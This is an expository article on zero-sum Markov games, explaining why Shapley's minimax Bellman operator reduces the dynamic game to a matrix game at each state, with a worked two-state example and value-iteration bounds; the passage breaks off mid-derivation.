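# Nash equilibria of zero-sum Markov games and the minimax Bellman operator: why per-state matrix games solve the dynamic problem

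## What is a zero-sum Markov game, and what counts as solving it?

A zero-sum Markov game, or stochastic game, models two opponents who interact repeatedly as their situation, called the state, changes. At each step, both players choose moves simultaneously. Their moves determine how much each player gains or loses and the probability of each possible next state. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is always the other's loss. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and moves, not on how the players got there.

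Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Economists, evolutionary biologists and computer scientists have since used it, and it is now a standard setting for research on several learning programs that act in the same environment. Shapley also showed that such games can be solved by adding the value of future play to every payoff and then solving an ordinary single-round game at each state. Stating this precisely requires two simpler models, the single-round game, in which opponents play once, and the Markov decision process, in which one player acts over time without an opponent.

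### One round: matrix games

In a matrix game, the maximiser picks a row i of a payoff table M and the minimiser picks a column j, without seeing each other's choices. The minimiser then pays the maximiser M_ij. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) opens with a small example in which a hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right, and a chooser names a hand and keeps whatever is in it. The payoff table has 1 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

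If the players may not randomise, the hider can limit the loss to 1 by always using the left hand, but the chooser can guarantee only 0, since either hand may be empty. Randomising lets both players guarantee the same amount. If the chooser names the left hand with probability 2/3, the expected gain is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 against one coin on the left and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 against two coins on the right. If the hider uses the left hand with probability 2/3, the expected loss is 2/3 whichever hand the chooser names. The chooser can therefore guarantee an expected gain of 2/3 and the hider can prevent a larger one, so the game is worth exactly 2/3 to the chooser.

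A probability distribution over rows or columns is a mixed strategy. If the maximiser uses x and the minimiser uses y, the expected payoff is Σ_ij x_i M_ij y_j. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite table behaves like the coin game:

max over x of min over y of Σ_ij x_i M_ij y_j = min over y of max over x of Σ_ij x_i M_ij y_j

This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is the value of the game, val[M]. On the left side the maximiser commits first and the minimiser replies, and on the right side the order is reversed. Committing first can never help, so the left side is at most the right side for any table. By the theorem, a player can announce an optimal mixed strategy in advance and lose nothing, as long as the actual draw stays secret.

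Finding val[M] is a routine computation. A mixed strategy x secures an amount v exactly when it earns at least v against each single column, because a mixture of columns can't hurt the maximiser more than the worst column in the mixture does. The maximiser's problem is therefore:

maximise v, subject to Σ_i x_i M_ij ≥ v for every column j, Σ_i x_i = 1, and x_i ≥ 0 for every i

Everything here is linear in the unknowns x and v, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even for large tables. The minimiser solves the mirror-image program of finding a distribution y and the smallest w such that Σ_j M_ij y_j ≤ w for every row i. The two programs are duals, so by the duality theorem of linear programming they have the same optimum, which proves von Neumann's theorem again. George Dantzig argued in 1951 that linear programs can also be turned into zero-sum games. Adler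 (2012) recounts in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games* that Dantzig noted one case in which this reverse reduction fails. That case doesn't affect computing val[M], which only requires turning games into programs.

One family of tables has a solution short enough to do by hand. Let a 2×2 table have positive numbers a and d on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The constraints are a·x₁ ≥ v and d·x₂ ≥ v, and v is largest when both hold with equality. That gives x₁ = d/(a+d), x₂ = a/(a+d) and

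val[M] = ad/(a+d)

The minimiser's optimal mixture has the same two probabilities. With a = 1 and d = 2, the formula gives 2/3, as in the coin game. The bigger prize gets the smaller probability because the minimiser is trying to keep the maximiser away from it.

### Many rounds, one player: Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, a single player moves through a finite set of states over time. In state s the player picks an action a, receives a payoff r(s,a), and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Play goes on forever, so to keep the total payoff finite, we usually multiply a payoff that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. If no single payoff exceeds R in absolute value, then no total exceeds R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ) in absolute value.

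The best achievable total from each state satisfies an equation named after Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

The bracket contains the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. A player who picks a maximising action in every state plays optimally. Remembering past states and actions wouldn't help, because the current state already contains everything relevant to the future. Randomising wouldn't help either, because an average of several numbers is never larger than the largest of them. This argument against randomising holds only when there is no opponent, since a predictable player in the coin game wins nothing.

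### The game itself

A zero-sum Markov game has both an opponent and a future. It consists of

- a finite set S of states;
- a finite set of actions for each player;
- a payoff r(s,a,b), which the minimiser pays the maximiser when they choose a and b in state s;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s,a,b);
- a discount factor γ.

At each step, both players see the current state and choose actions simultaneously. The minimiser then pays the maximiser, each player sees the other's action, and the game moves to a randomly drawn next state. The game reduces to a matrix game when γ = 0, because only the first payment counts, and to a Markov decision process when the minimiser has only one action in every state.

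A policy is a player's complete rule for choosing actions. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, distinguishes three levels of generality. A history-dependent policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every possible record of past states and moves. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps played so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it uses the same distribution whenever play returns to that state. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, notes that letting a player draw a whole deterministic plan at random before the first move adds nothing, because by a theorem of Harold Kuhn any such draw produces the same distribution over plays as some policy that randomises step by step.

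Write x for the maximiser's policy and y for the minimiser's. When play starts in state s, their expected discounted total is

V(s; x, y) = E[ r(s₀,a₀,b₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁,b₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂,b₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

If both policies are stationary, this number equals the expected payoff at s plus γ times the expected total from the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and Farina shows that these equations have exactly one solution when γ < 1.

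If only the minimiser's policy y is stationary, the maximiser faces a Markov decision process, as Neyman observes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*. The minimiser's random choices become part of the environment, so the payoff for action a in state s is the average of r(s,a,b) over the minimiser's choice of b, and the transition probabilities average in the same way. Finding a best response, the policy that does best against a fixed stationary opponent, is therefore a one-player problem, and a deterministic stationary policy solves it.

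The value of the game from state s is the amount that each side can enforce when play starts there:

V*(s) = max over x of min over y of V(s; x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(s; x, y)

Here x and y range over all policies, including history-dependent ones. Shapley proved that the two expressions are equal and that stationary policies attain them.

Conventions vary between authors. Renault writes λ for 1−γ and multiplies every total by λ, which gives a weighted average of the payoffs. A value of 2 at γ = 1/2 then becomes 1. The rescaling does not change the optimal strategies.

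### Stopping and discounting

In Shapley's paper, every pair of moves in every state has a positive probability of ending the game, and the players add up their payoffs until then without a discount factor. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, bounds this sum. If s_min is the smallest stopping probability and M the largest absolute payoff, the expected total is at most M + (1−s_min)M + (1−s_min)²M + … = M/s_min.

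That is the discounted bound with 1−s_min in place of γ, and the stopping and discounted formulations describe the same class of games. If the stopping probability is always 1−γ, the players reach step t with probability γ^t, so a payoff of r at step t adds γ^t r to the expectation, just as it would under discounting. If the stopping probabilities differ from move to move, we can get an equivalent discounted game by setting γ = 1−s_min, dividing every original transition probability by γ, and sending the leftover probability to an extra state where all payoffs are zero forever. Each original transition then has its old weight once multiplied by γ. A discount factor of 0.99 can therefore represent either impatience or a 1% chance each round that the game ends.

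### Games in which the players take turns

In many games, such as backgammon, only one player has a decision to make at any moment. These turn-based games, also called games of perfect information, fit the definition if we give the waiting player a single dummy action. In *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, every state belongs to one player, and the game is a Markov decision process if the maximiser owns every state that involves a choice. The payoff table at each state of a turn-based game has only one row or one column, so its value is a minimum or maximum and neither player needs to randomise.

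### A two-state example

The following game, from Raghavan's *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, has two states, A and B, and γ = 1/2. In state A, each player picks 1 or 2.

| In state A | Minimiser plays 1 | Minimiser plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser plays 1 | pays 3, stay in A | pays 0, move to B |
| Maximiser plays 2 | pays 0, move to B | pays 1, stay in A |

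In state B the payoff is 0 forever, whatever the players do. The stopping version is perhaps easier to picture. In each round, the players either match or mismatch. If they mismatch, the game ends and nobody pays. If they match, the minimiser pays, and a fair coin flip determines whether there is another round.

Plainly V*(B) = 0, so everything turns on A. Let the maximiser play 1 with probability p each time, and let the minimiser play 1 with probability q. They match on 1 with probability pq and on 2 with probability (1−p)(1−q), so the total v from A satisfies

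v = 3pq + (1−p)(1−q) + ½ [ pq + (1−p)(1−q) ] v

If both toss fair coins, this reads v = 1 + v/4, and v = 4/3.

Tossing fair coins is not an equilibrium. If the minimiser tosses a coin and the maximiser always plays 1, then v = 3/2 + v/4, so v = 2. If the maximiser tosses a coin and the minimiser always plays 2, then v = 1/2 + v/4, so v = 2/3. Each player could therefore do better by 2/3 by switching while the other kept tossing a coin.

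### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

A pair of policies (x, y) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing policy alone. For a zero-sum Markov game this means that, from every state s and for all alternative policies x′ and y′,

V(s; x′, y) ≤ V(s; x, y) ≤ V(s; x, y′)

The left inequality means that the maximiser cannot do better by changing policy, and the right inequality means that the minimiser cannot either. The alternative policies may depend on history in any way, even when x and y are stationary.

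The right half of the chain of inequalities also means that x earns at least V(s; x, y) against every opponent, and the left half means that y concedes at most V(s; x, y) to every opponent. The value V*(s) is the only number that both players can enforce, so V(s; x, y) = V*(s), and an equilibrium is a pair of policies that each secure the value. Conversely, if x guarantees at least V*(s) and y concedes at most V*(s), then together they produce exactly V*(s), and neither player can gain by deviating because the other's guarantee still holds.

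Equilibria are therefore interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then x and y′ each secure the value, so (x, y′) is also an equilibrium with the same payoff. The players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play, as they may need to when payoffs don't sum to zero. Solving the game thus means finding V* and any one optimal policy for each player.

However, the exact solution of a simultaneous-move game can be irrational even when its data are rational. The description of the two-state example contains only whole numbers and one half, but V*(A) = (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.07, and Raghavan points out that the optimal policies also have irrational probabilities. No finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can compute these numbers from the data. (Turn-based games with rational data always have a rational solution.) A useful notion of solving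 simultaneous-move games therefore has to tolerate a small error.

Call a pair (x, y) an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing policy alone. A closely related measure is the Nash gap, or exploitability, of the pair:

gap(s; x, y) = max over x′ of V(s; x′, y) − min over y′ of V(s; x, y′)

This gap is the value the maximiser earns by best responding to y, minus the value the minimiser concedes by best responding to x. Its maximum over all starting states gives a single number. Adding and subtracting V(s; x, y) splits the gap into the amounts the maximiser and the minimiser could each gain by deviating alone. Neither amount can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at equilibrium, a gap of at most ε implies that the pair is ε-Nash, and an ε-Nash pair has a gap of at most 2ε.

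The example attains both extremes. When both players toss fair coins, each could gain 2/3 by switching strategy, so the pair is 2/3-Nash and its gap is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3, twice as much. If the minimiser instead always plays 2 while the maximiser keeps tossing the coin, the minimiser is already playing a best response, but the maximiser could raise the total from 2/3 to 2 by always playing 2. The gap is again 4/3, and all of it is the maximiser's possible gain, so the pair is only 4/3-Nash.

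The gap can be computed without knowing V*. For stationary policies, this means solving two Markov decision processes, one for each player's best response, and their solutions also give lower and upper bounds on V*. With the fair coins, these bounds put V*(A) between 2/3 and 2.

### Why a finite calculation is not obviously enough

Checking a proposed solution is therefore fairly easy, but finding one looks much harder, because von Neumann's theorem and the linear program apply only to finite tables, and each player in a Markov game has infinitely many policies.

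Von Neumann's theorem still doesn't apply directly if we restrict the players to stationary policies, because it relies on an expected payoff that is linear in each player's probabilities, and the discounted total of a Markov game generally isn't. Suppose the minimiser in the example plays 1 with probability 1/4, which would be optimal if the table at A were the whole game. A maximiser who always plays 1 gets 6/7, and one who always plays 2 gets 6/5. If the total were linear, a maximiser who tosses a fair coin every round would get the average of these, 36/35, but the actual total is exactly 1. The minimiser's mixture is also not optimal in the Markov game. It holds the maximiser to 3/4 in a single round, which is the value of the table, but over many rounds it concedes up to 6/5, well above the game's true value of about 1.07, because the table leaves out the value of staying in A.

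The other way to get a finite table is to stop the game after a fixed number of steps. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* describes the standard reduction, in which each player chooses a master plan for the whole finite game in advance, and the game becomes one large matrix game over master plans. Discounting keeps the effect of stopping early small, because everything after the first T steps is worth at most γ^T R/(1−γ). Stopping the example after 10 rounds changes no total by more than 0.006.

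The table grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Play stays in A only while the players' moves match, so a player still in A has learned only that they have always matched, and a master plan for T rounds is a list of T moves. Each side therefore has 2^T plans, which makes a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns for 10 rounds and more than a million of each for 20. This example is as small as such games get, and its discount factor is low enough that relatively few rounds give good accuracy. At γ = 0.99 the same accuracy takes more than a thousand rounds, and the table has more than 2^1000 rows.

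## Why is it enough to solve one matrix game at each state?

Shapley avoided both the enormous tables and the lack of linearity by looking at one step at a time and using a single number per state to represent everything that happens later. Thuijsman (1992), in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games*, describes Shapley's 1953 paper as combining dynamic programming, Bellman's method for one-player problems, with von Neumann's matrix games.

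### The matrix game at a state

Raghavan introduces the idea with a story in which each player makes one move and God then plays the rest of the game for both sides. If the players know what God's play is worth from every state, their only remaining decision is a move in an ordinary matrix game.

Let V(s′) be the worth to the maximiser of play that starts in state s′. If the players choose a and b in state s, the maximiser gets the immediate payoff plus the discounted worth of wherever the game goes next. The auxiliary matrix game M_s(V) is the table with these entries:

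M_s(V)_ab = r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′)

V is a fixed list of numbers here, so the entries are constants. The expected payoff is therefore linear in each player's mixture, von Neumann's theorem applies, and a small linear program finds the value. Doing this at every state turns the list V into a new list TV:

(TV)(s) = val[M_s(V)]

Game theorists call T the Shapley operator, and researchers in machine learning usually call it the minimax Bellman operator. If the minimiser has only one action at every state, each table has a single column, val is a maximum over rows, and TV = V is Bellman's equation for a Markov decision process.

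In the two-state example, a match in A pays 3 or 1 and keeps play in A, while a mismatch pays nothing and moves play to B. The worth of B is 0, so with v for the worth of A the table at A is

M_A(V) = [[3 + v/2, 0], [0, 1 + v/2]]

This is circular, because the table at A contains the worth of A, which is supposed to be the value of that table. We need a list V that T leaves unchanged, and Shapley began by showing that exactly one such list exists.

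### How much can the value of a table change?

Suppose two tables M and N have the same shape and no entry of one differs from the matching entry of the other by more than δ. Then their values also differ by at most δ:

|val[M] − val[N]| ≤ max over i, j of |M_ij − N_ij|

To prove it, let x be an optimal mixture for the maximiser in M. It earns at least val[M] against every column of M. Every entry of N is at least the matching entry of M minus δ, so x earns at least val[M] − δ against every column of N. Therefore val[N] ≥ val[M] − δ. Swapping M and N gives the other half of the inequality. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which extends tree search to games with simultaneous moves, derives all its convergence results from this inequality.

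In the coin game of the previous section, raising the two prizes from 1 and 2 to 1.1 and 2.1 increases the value from 0.667 to 0.722. This increase of about 0.055 is well under the permitted 0.1 because the zeros in the table don't change. Raising all four entries by 0.1 would increase the value by exactly 0.1.

Nearly the same argument shows that val is monotone. If every entry of N is at least as large as the matching entry of M, then x earns at least val[M] in N, so val[N] ≥ val[M].

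### One fixed point and no more

Measure the distance between two lists V and W by their largest difference at any state, written ‖V − W‖. The entries of M_s(V) and M_s(W) have the same immediate payoffs, so they differ only by

γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) [V(s′) − W(s′)]

The sum is an average of differences, none larger than ‖V − W‖ in absolute value, so no entry changes by more than γ‖V − W‖. By the inequality for tables, the values can't change by more than that either:

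‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

T therefore multiplies every distance by at most γ, which makes it a contraction. Sorin derives the same inequality in *Discounted Stochastic Games* without comparing tables, using two properties of T. First, T is monotone, meaning that V ≤ W at every state implies TV ≤ TW, because larger continuation values make larger entries. Second, adding a constant c to every number in V raises TV by γc. If δ is the distance between V and W, then V ≤ W + δ at every state, so TV ≤ TW + γδ. The same holds with V and W exchanged, so the distance between TV and TW is at most γδ.

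No factor smaller than γ works in general, because adding a constant c to V changes TV by exactly γc. For some pairs of lists, though, the distance shrinks more than the factor γ guarantees. In the example, T takes the guess v = 0 to 3/4 and the guess v = 1 to 3.5 × 1.5 / 5 = 1.05. The distance falls from 1 to 0.30, below the bound of 0.50 for γ = 1/2, because play sometimes moves to B, where the two guesses agree.

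Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem completes the argument, since every contraction on lists of real numbers has exactly one fixed point. There can't be two, because lists V and W that T leaves unchanged would satisfy ‖V − W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, which forces the distance to be zero. To see that there is one, start from any list and apply T again and again. Each change is at most γ times the last, so the changes add up to a finite amount and the lists settle on a limit, which T leaves unchanged because T is continuous. (Repeating T is also a practical way to compute the limit.) Write V* for this limit, so that

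V*(s) = val[M_s(V*)] for every state s

This is Shapley's equation. In his version of the game, where every pair of moves has some chance of ending play, the shrinking factor is 1 − s_min instead of γ, as Kalogiannis works out. The argument requires this factor to be below 1. With γ = 1 and no stopping, the equation for a single state has no solution if the reward is always 1 and infinitely many if it is always 0.

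Because T is monotone, we can quickly bound V* without computing it. If TV ≤ V at every state, then applying T repeatedly never raises the values. The values converge to V*, so V* ≤ V. Similarly, if TV ≥ V at every state, then V* ≥ V. In the example, T maps 2 to 4 × 2 / 6 = 4/3 and 1 to 1.05, so V*(A) lies between 1 and 2.

### Solving the example

By the formula for tables with zeros off the diagonal, Shapley's equation at A is

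v = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2) / (4 + v)

Multiplying out gives 3v² + 8v − 12 = 0, with roots (−4 ± 2√13)/3. The negative root, about −3.74, does not solve Shapley's equation, because it makes the entry 1 + v/2 negative and the formula ad/(a+d) holds only for positive a and d. So V*(A) is the positive root, (2√13 − 4)/3 ≈ 1.0704.

With this number in place, the table at A is

M_A(V*) = [[3.535, 0], [0, 1.535]]

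Both players' optimal mixture puts probability 1.535/5.070 ≈ 0.303 on move 1 (exactly, (√13 − 3)/2). With only the immediate payoffs, 3 and 1 on the diagonal, that probability was 1/4. Continuing adds 0.535 to the payoff for either match, which brings the ratio of the two payoffs closer to 1 and moves the mixture toward an even split.

A maximiser who ignores the future and plays move 1 with probability 1/4 secures a total of only 6/7, or 0.857, the lower of the two totals found for that mixture in the previous section. Playing move 1 with probability 0.303 instead gives a total of 1.070, whichever move the minimiser repeats.

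Randomising matters just as much. Suppose the players can't mix. If the maximiser has to show a move first in every round, the minimiser always mismatches and the maximiser gets 0. If the minimiser has to show a move first, the maximiser always matches. The minimiser's better choice is then 2, which gives the maximiser 1 now and v/2 later, so v = 1 + v/2 and v = 2. Replacing val with a max-min or min-max over pure moves would still give a contraction, so a program using it would converge to 0 or 2 with no sign of error. Those are the values of the two turn-based games, not of the simultaneous game.

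### The fixed point is the value of the real game

So far V* is only the solution of an equation. We still have to prove that each player can enforce V*(s) when play starts in s, whatever policy the opponent uses.

Let x* be a stationary policy that plays an optimal mixture of M_s(V*) whenever play is in state s. Such a policy is greedy for V*. Let the minimiser use any policy y, which may depend on the entire record of past states and moves. Suppose play has reached state s_t after some history h_t. Given that history, y prescribes some mixture over the columns. By the definition of an optimal mixture, x* earns at least val[M_{s_t}(V*)] against every column, and so against every mixture of columns. Hence

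E[ r_t + γ V*(s_{t+1}) | h_t ] ≥ val[M_{s_t}(V*)] = V*(s_t)

This argument relies on the rule that the minimiser's mixture may depend on the whole past and on full knowledge of x*, but not on the move the maximiser is currently drawing. In the example, a minimiser who could see that move would hold the maximiser to 0.

Now keep a running account for the maximiser, consisting of the discounted payoffs received so far plus the discounted worth of the current state:

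K_n = r_0 + γ r_1 + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n V*(s_n)

The inequality means that the expected account never falls from one step to the next. It starts at K_0 = V*(s), so E[K_n] ≥ V*(s) for every n. Shapley interpreted this as a modified game in which play stops after n steps and the minimiser then pays the maximiser V*(s_n). In that game, a maximiser using x* gets at least V*(s) on average.

The real game continues instead of settling up. Its payoffs from step n onward add up to at least −γ^n R/(1−γ), where R is the largest absolute payoff. The settlement itself is at most γ^n R/(1−γ), because no entry of M_s(V*) exceeds R + γ max|V*| in absolute value, so max|V*| ≤ R + γ max|V*|. Replacing the settlement by real play therefore costs the maximiser at most the sum of these two amounts:

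V(s; x*, y) ≥ V*(s) − 2γ^n R/(1−γ)

The left side doesn't depend on n, and the last term goes to zero as n grows. So V(s; x*, y) ≥ V*(s).

The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to the minimiser. A stationary policy y* that plays the minimiser's optimal mixture in M_s(V*) at each state s limits any opponent to at most V*(s) from s. Since x* guarantees the maximiser at least V*(s), V*(s) is the value of the game from s. This holds at every state, so (x*, y*) is a stationary Nash equilibrium. Neither player can gain by deviating from it, even by randomising over whole plans, remembering the past or threatening to retaliate.

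In the example, the maximiser's mixture earns 0.303 × 3.535 = 1.070 against column 1 of M_A(V*) and 0.697 × 1.535 = 1.070 against column 2, so the expected account stays level whatever the minimiser does. Even a minimiser who learns from a long record of play that the maximiser chooses move 1 about 30% of the time cannot use this to reduce the maximiser's expected payoff.

*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) uses a shorter proof for a smoothed version of the game, in which an added term makes the optimal mixtures at every state unique. To adapt the proof to Shapley's game, fix x* and a stationary opponent y, and let T_{x*,y} be the operator that adds the expected payoff under these two policies to γ times the expected V of the next state. Because x* is optimal in the matrix game at every state, T_{x*,y}V* ≥ V* at each state. The operator is monotone,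 so applying it repeatedly to V* never lowers the values. They converge to the true totals V(s; x*, y), so V(s; x*, y) ≥ V*(s). This proves the bound only for stationary opponents. Extending it to all opponents requires the earlier fact that a fixed stationary policy always has a stationary best response, which the running-account argument doesn't use.

Sorin also gives a version of the theorem for approximately optimal play. If x plays a mixture that guarantees at least the value of M_s(V*) minus ε at each state, then x loses at most ε in expectation at the first step, γε at the second and so on, for a total of at most ε/(1−γ). This bound assumes that the player has the correct V*, and errors in V add to the loss.

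Because of Shapley's theorem, many later authors exclude history-dependent policies from the start. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025), for instance, defines the equilibrium over stationary policies only, on the grounds that neither player can gain from a more complicated policy.

### Why one number per state is enough

The reduction relies on two features of the game. First, everything relevant about the future depends only on the current state, so one number for each possible next state can replace the rest of the game from that state on. If the payoffs or transitions also depended on how play had reached a state, V would need a separate entry for each way of reaching it.

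The argument also depends on the players having opposed interests. From s′ onward, the maximiser can guarantee V*(s′) and the minimiser can prevent anything more. Both players therefore assign the same value to reaching s′, and either would accept a payment of V*(s′) instead of playing on. When payoffs don't sum to zero, each player has their own continuation value, and these values can depend on which of several equilibria the players expect, so the matrix at a state no longer has fixed entries.

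Shapley's theorem also restores linearity. The discounted total isn't linear in a stationary policy because changing the mixture at A changes what the player does now and on every later visit to A. In M_A(V*), the constants already account for later visits, so changing the mixture affects only the present move and the payoff is linear in the mixture.

"Solving one matrix game at each state" makes the job sound a little easier than it is, because the games are linked. Each table contains the values of the others, so Shapley's equation is a system of nonlinear equations with one unknown per state. One way to see the nonlinearity is to write the whole system as a single optimisation problem. By the bracketing argument, V* is the smallest list with TV ≤ V, so it is the solution of:

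minimise Σ_s V(s), subject to Σ_b y_s(b) [ r(s,a,b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a,b) V(s′) ] ≤ V(s) for every s and a

Here y_s is the minimiser's mixture at s, which is also unknown. The constraints contain products of the unknowns y_s(b) and V(s′), so this is not a linear program. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, uses nonlinear programming to give another proof of Shapley's result. If the minimiser's moves don't affect the transitions, P doesn't depend on b, so the probabilities y_s(b) multiplying V(s′) add up to 1 and the products disappear. Raghavan describes such games, in which one player controls all the transitions, as efficiently solvable by linear programming.

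The proof depends little on the number of states being finite. Sorin gives three conditions that a larger game has to satisfy. Every auxiliary game must have a value, T must map some complete class of bounded functions into itself, and the players must be able to choose near-optimal mixtures that vary measurably with the state, so that expected totals make sense. *Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games* (2026) applies the theorem to a game with a continuous set of states, in which a defender keeps changing a computer system's configuration against attackers who linger inside it. Its proof that T is a contraction takes one sentence, because it needs the same three facts about averages, val and the factor γ as the finite case.

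### Must every equilibrium come from the matrix games?

If both players use optimal mixtures in M_s(V*) at every state s, their policies form an equilibrium. Conversely, a stationary policy is optimal from every state only if its mixture at each state s is optimal in M_s(V*), a result Thuijsman credits to Vrieze and Tijs (1980).

Suppose a stationary policy x guarantees V* from every state but plays a mixture at some state s that is not optimal in M_s(V*). Then some column b of that matrix gives x an expected payoff below V*(s). Let the minimiser play b once and follow y* afterwards. Since y* holds the maximiser to at most V*(s′) from the next state s′ on, the expected total from s is at most the payoff of x against column b, which is less than V*(s). This contradicts the guarantee.

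A stationary policy is therefore optimal exactly when it plays an optimal mixed strategy in the matrix game at every state. A player with several optimal mixed strategies at one state can pick any of them, whatever they choose at other states.

The converse fails if the policies need only be an equilibrium from one starting state. In the running example, play that starts in B stays there and every reward there is zero, so every pair of policies is an equilibrium from B, including the pair in which both players toss fair coins in A.

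The failure can also involve a state that one player could reach but chooses not to. Add to the example a state C where only the minimiser has a choice: give the maximiser 1/10 and move to B, or give nothing and move to A. Under optimal play, the minimiser would lose 1.070/2 = 0.535 by moving to A, so it should move to B. Now let the maximiser toss a fair coin in A, which secures only 2/3 there. The minimiser would still lose at least 1/3 by moving to A, so moving to B remains its best reply. The maximiser has no move in C, so it can't improve either. The two policies are therefore an equilibrium from C, even though the maximiser's policy is not optimal in A.

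*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) defines a stationary equilibrium by what players could gain by deviating when the starting state is drawn from a given distribution, and a perfect equilibrium by what they could gain from any starting state. Economists call the latter a Markov perfect equilibrium. The previous section's definition of Nash equilibrium requires the inequalities to hold from every state, so it corresponds to the perfect kind. Under that definition, a stationary pair is an equilibrium exactly when both players' mixtures are optimal in every M_s(V*).

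### A fixed number of rounds

If everyone knows that the game will end after n rounds, the same reduction works with a different V for each round. Let V_k(s) be the value of the game from state s with k rounds left, and set V_0(s) = 0. Then

V_k(s) = val[M_s(V_(k−1))]

Renault proves this by induction. With k rounds left in state s, the maximiser plays an optimal mixed strategy in the matrix game M_s(V_(k−1)), then plays optimally in the remaining k − 1 rounds. This guarantees an expected total payoff of at least val[M_s(V_(k−1))], and the minimiser can hold the total to the same number in the same way. We solve the last round first and work back to the beginning, which is called backward induction.

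In the last round of the example, the table at A has 3 and 1 on the diagonal, its value is 3/4, and both players choose move 1 with probability 1/4. With two rounds left, the diagonal entries are 3.375 and 1.375, the value is 297/304 (about 0.977), and the probability of move 1 is 11/38 (about 0.289). The optimal policy depends on the number of rounds left as well as on the state, so it is Markovian but not stationary. With infinitely many rounds, the players face the same situation whenever play is in A, so they can use the same mixture each time.

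In a 20-round version of the example, each player had more than a million master plans. Backward induction replaces the table of those plans with twenty 2×2 tables. In general, it needs one table per state per round.

This induction works without discounting, which is needed only when there is no last round to start from. With γ = 1 and two rounds, for example, the diagonal entries at A are 3.75 and 1.75, and the value is about 1.193.

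When γ < 1, backward induction gives another proof that V* is the value of the infinite game, which Kalogiannis presents as the first half of Shapley's argument. Applying T n times to the zero list gives V_n, so V_n converges to V*. A player who can secure some amount over n rounds can secure it in the infinite game too, minus at most γ^n R/(1−γ) for the later rounds. The amounts that the maximiser can guarantee and the minimiser can enforce in the infinite game are therefore both within this bound of V_n(s) for every n, so both equal V*(s). However, the policies from this proof depend on how many rounds remain, and the infinite game has no last round. Shapley needed the argument with the settlement to show that a stationary policy is enough.

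The induction can also start from an estimate V of each state's value instead of zero. After n steps, it gives the value of an n-round game with final payoff V(s_n), and two estimates that differ by at most δ give results that differ by at most γ^n δ. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* uses this bound for its tree search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates the value of what follows.

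## How does value iteration reach the answer, and how fast?

Value iteration starts from an arbitrary list of values and applies T repeatedly. This is the procedure in Shapley's proof that T has exactly one fixed point, and game theorists also call it Shapley's algorithm. It stores only one number per state, and we can calculate in advance how many rounds it takes to come within a given distance of V*.

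### One sweep

Start with any list V, usually all zeros. One application of T to the whole list is a sweep:

1. At each state s, fill in the table M_s(V).
2. Solve the linear program for each table to get val[M_s(V)].
3. Replace every V(s) by val[M_s(V)] and start the next sweep from the new list.

Suppose there are |S| states and the players have m and n moves. The first step fills in |S|mn entries, each a sum over the possible next states, so it takes at most |S|²mn multiplications. The second step solves |S| linear programs, each with m + 1 unknowns and n constraints besides the requirement that x be a probability distribution. With 15 states and 15 moves per player, that is at most about 50,000 multiplications and 15 programs with 16 unknowns each.

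Adding states increases the number of linear programs but not their size. Federgruen (1980), in *Successive Approximation Methods in Undiscounted Stochastic Games*, considers this the main advantage of such methods for large games, because the rival algorithms of the time solved a system of at least |S| equations at every step. Turn-based games need no linear programs.

After k sweeps from V = 0, V(s) is the value of the game that starts in s and ends after k steps, by the backward induction in the previous section. If no payoff is negative, extra steps cannot hurt the maximiser, so the values increase toward V*.

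In the two-state example V(B) stays at 0, and each sweep replaces v = V(A) by (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2)/(4 + v). Starting from 0, this gives:

| Sweeps | V(A) | Distance to V*(A) | Distance ÷ previous distance | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0704 | | 1.0704 |
| 1 | 0.7500 | 0.3204 | 0.299 | 0.5352 |
| 2 | 0.9770 | 0.0934 | 0.292 | 0.2676 |
| 3 | 1.0433 | 0.0270 | 0.290 | 0.1338 |
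| 4 | 1.0625 | 0.0078 | 0.289 | 0.0669 |
| 5 | 1.0681 | 0.0023 | 0.289 | 0.0334 |

### How many sweeps?

The guarantee in the last column comes from the contraction property. Write V_k for the list after k sweeps. Since V* = TV*,

‖V_k − V*‖ = ‖TV_(k−1) − TV*‖ ≤ γ ‖V_(k−1) − V*‖

and repeating the step k times gives

‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V_0 − V*‖

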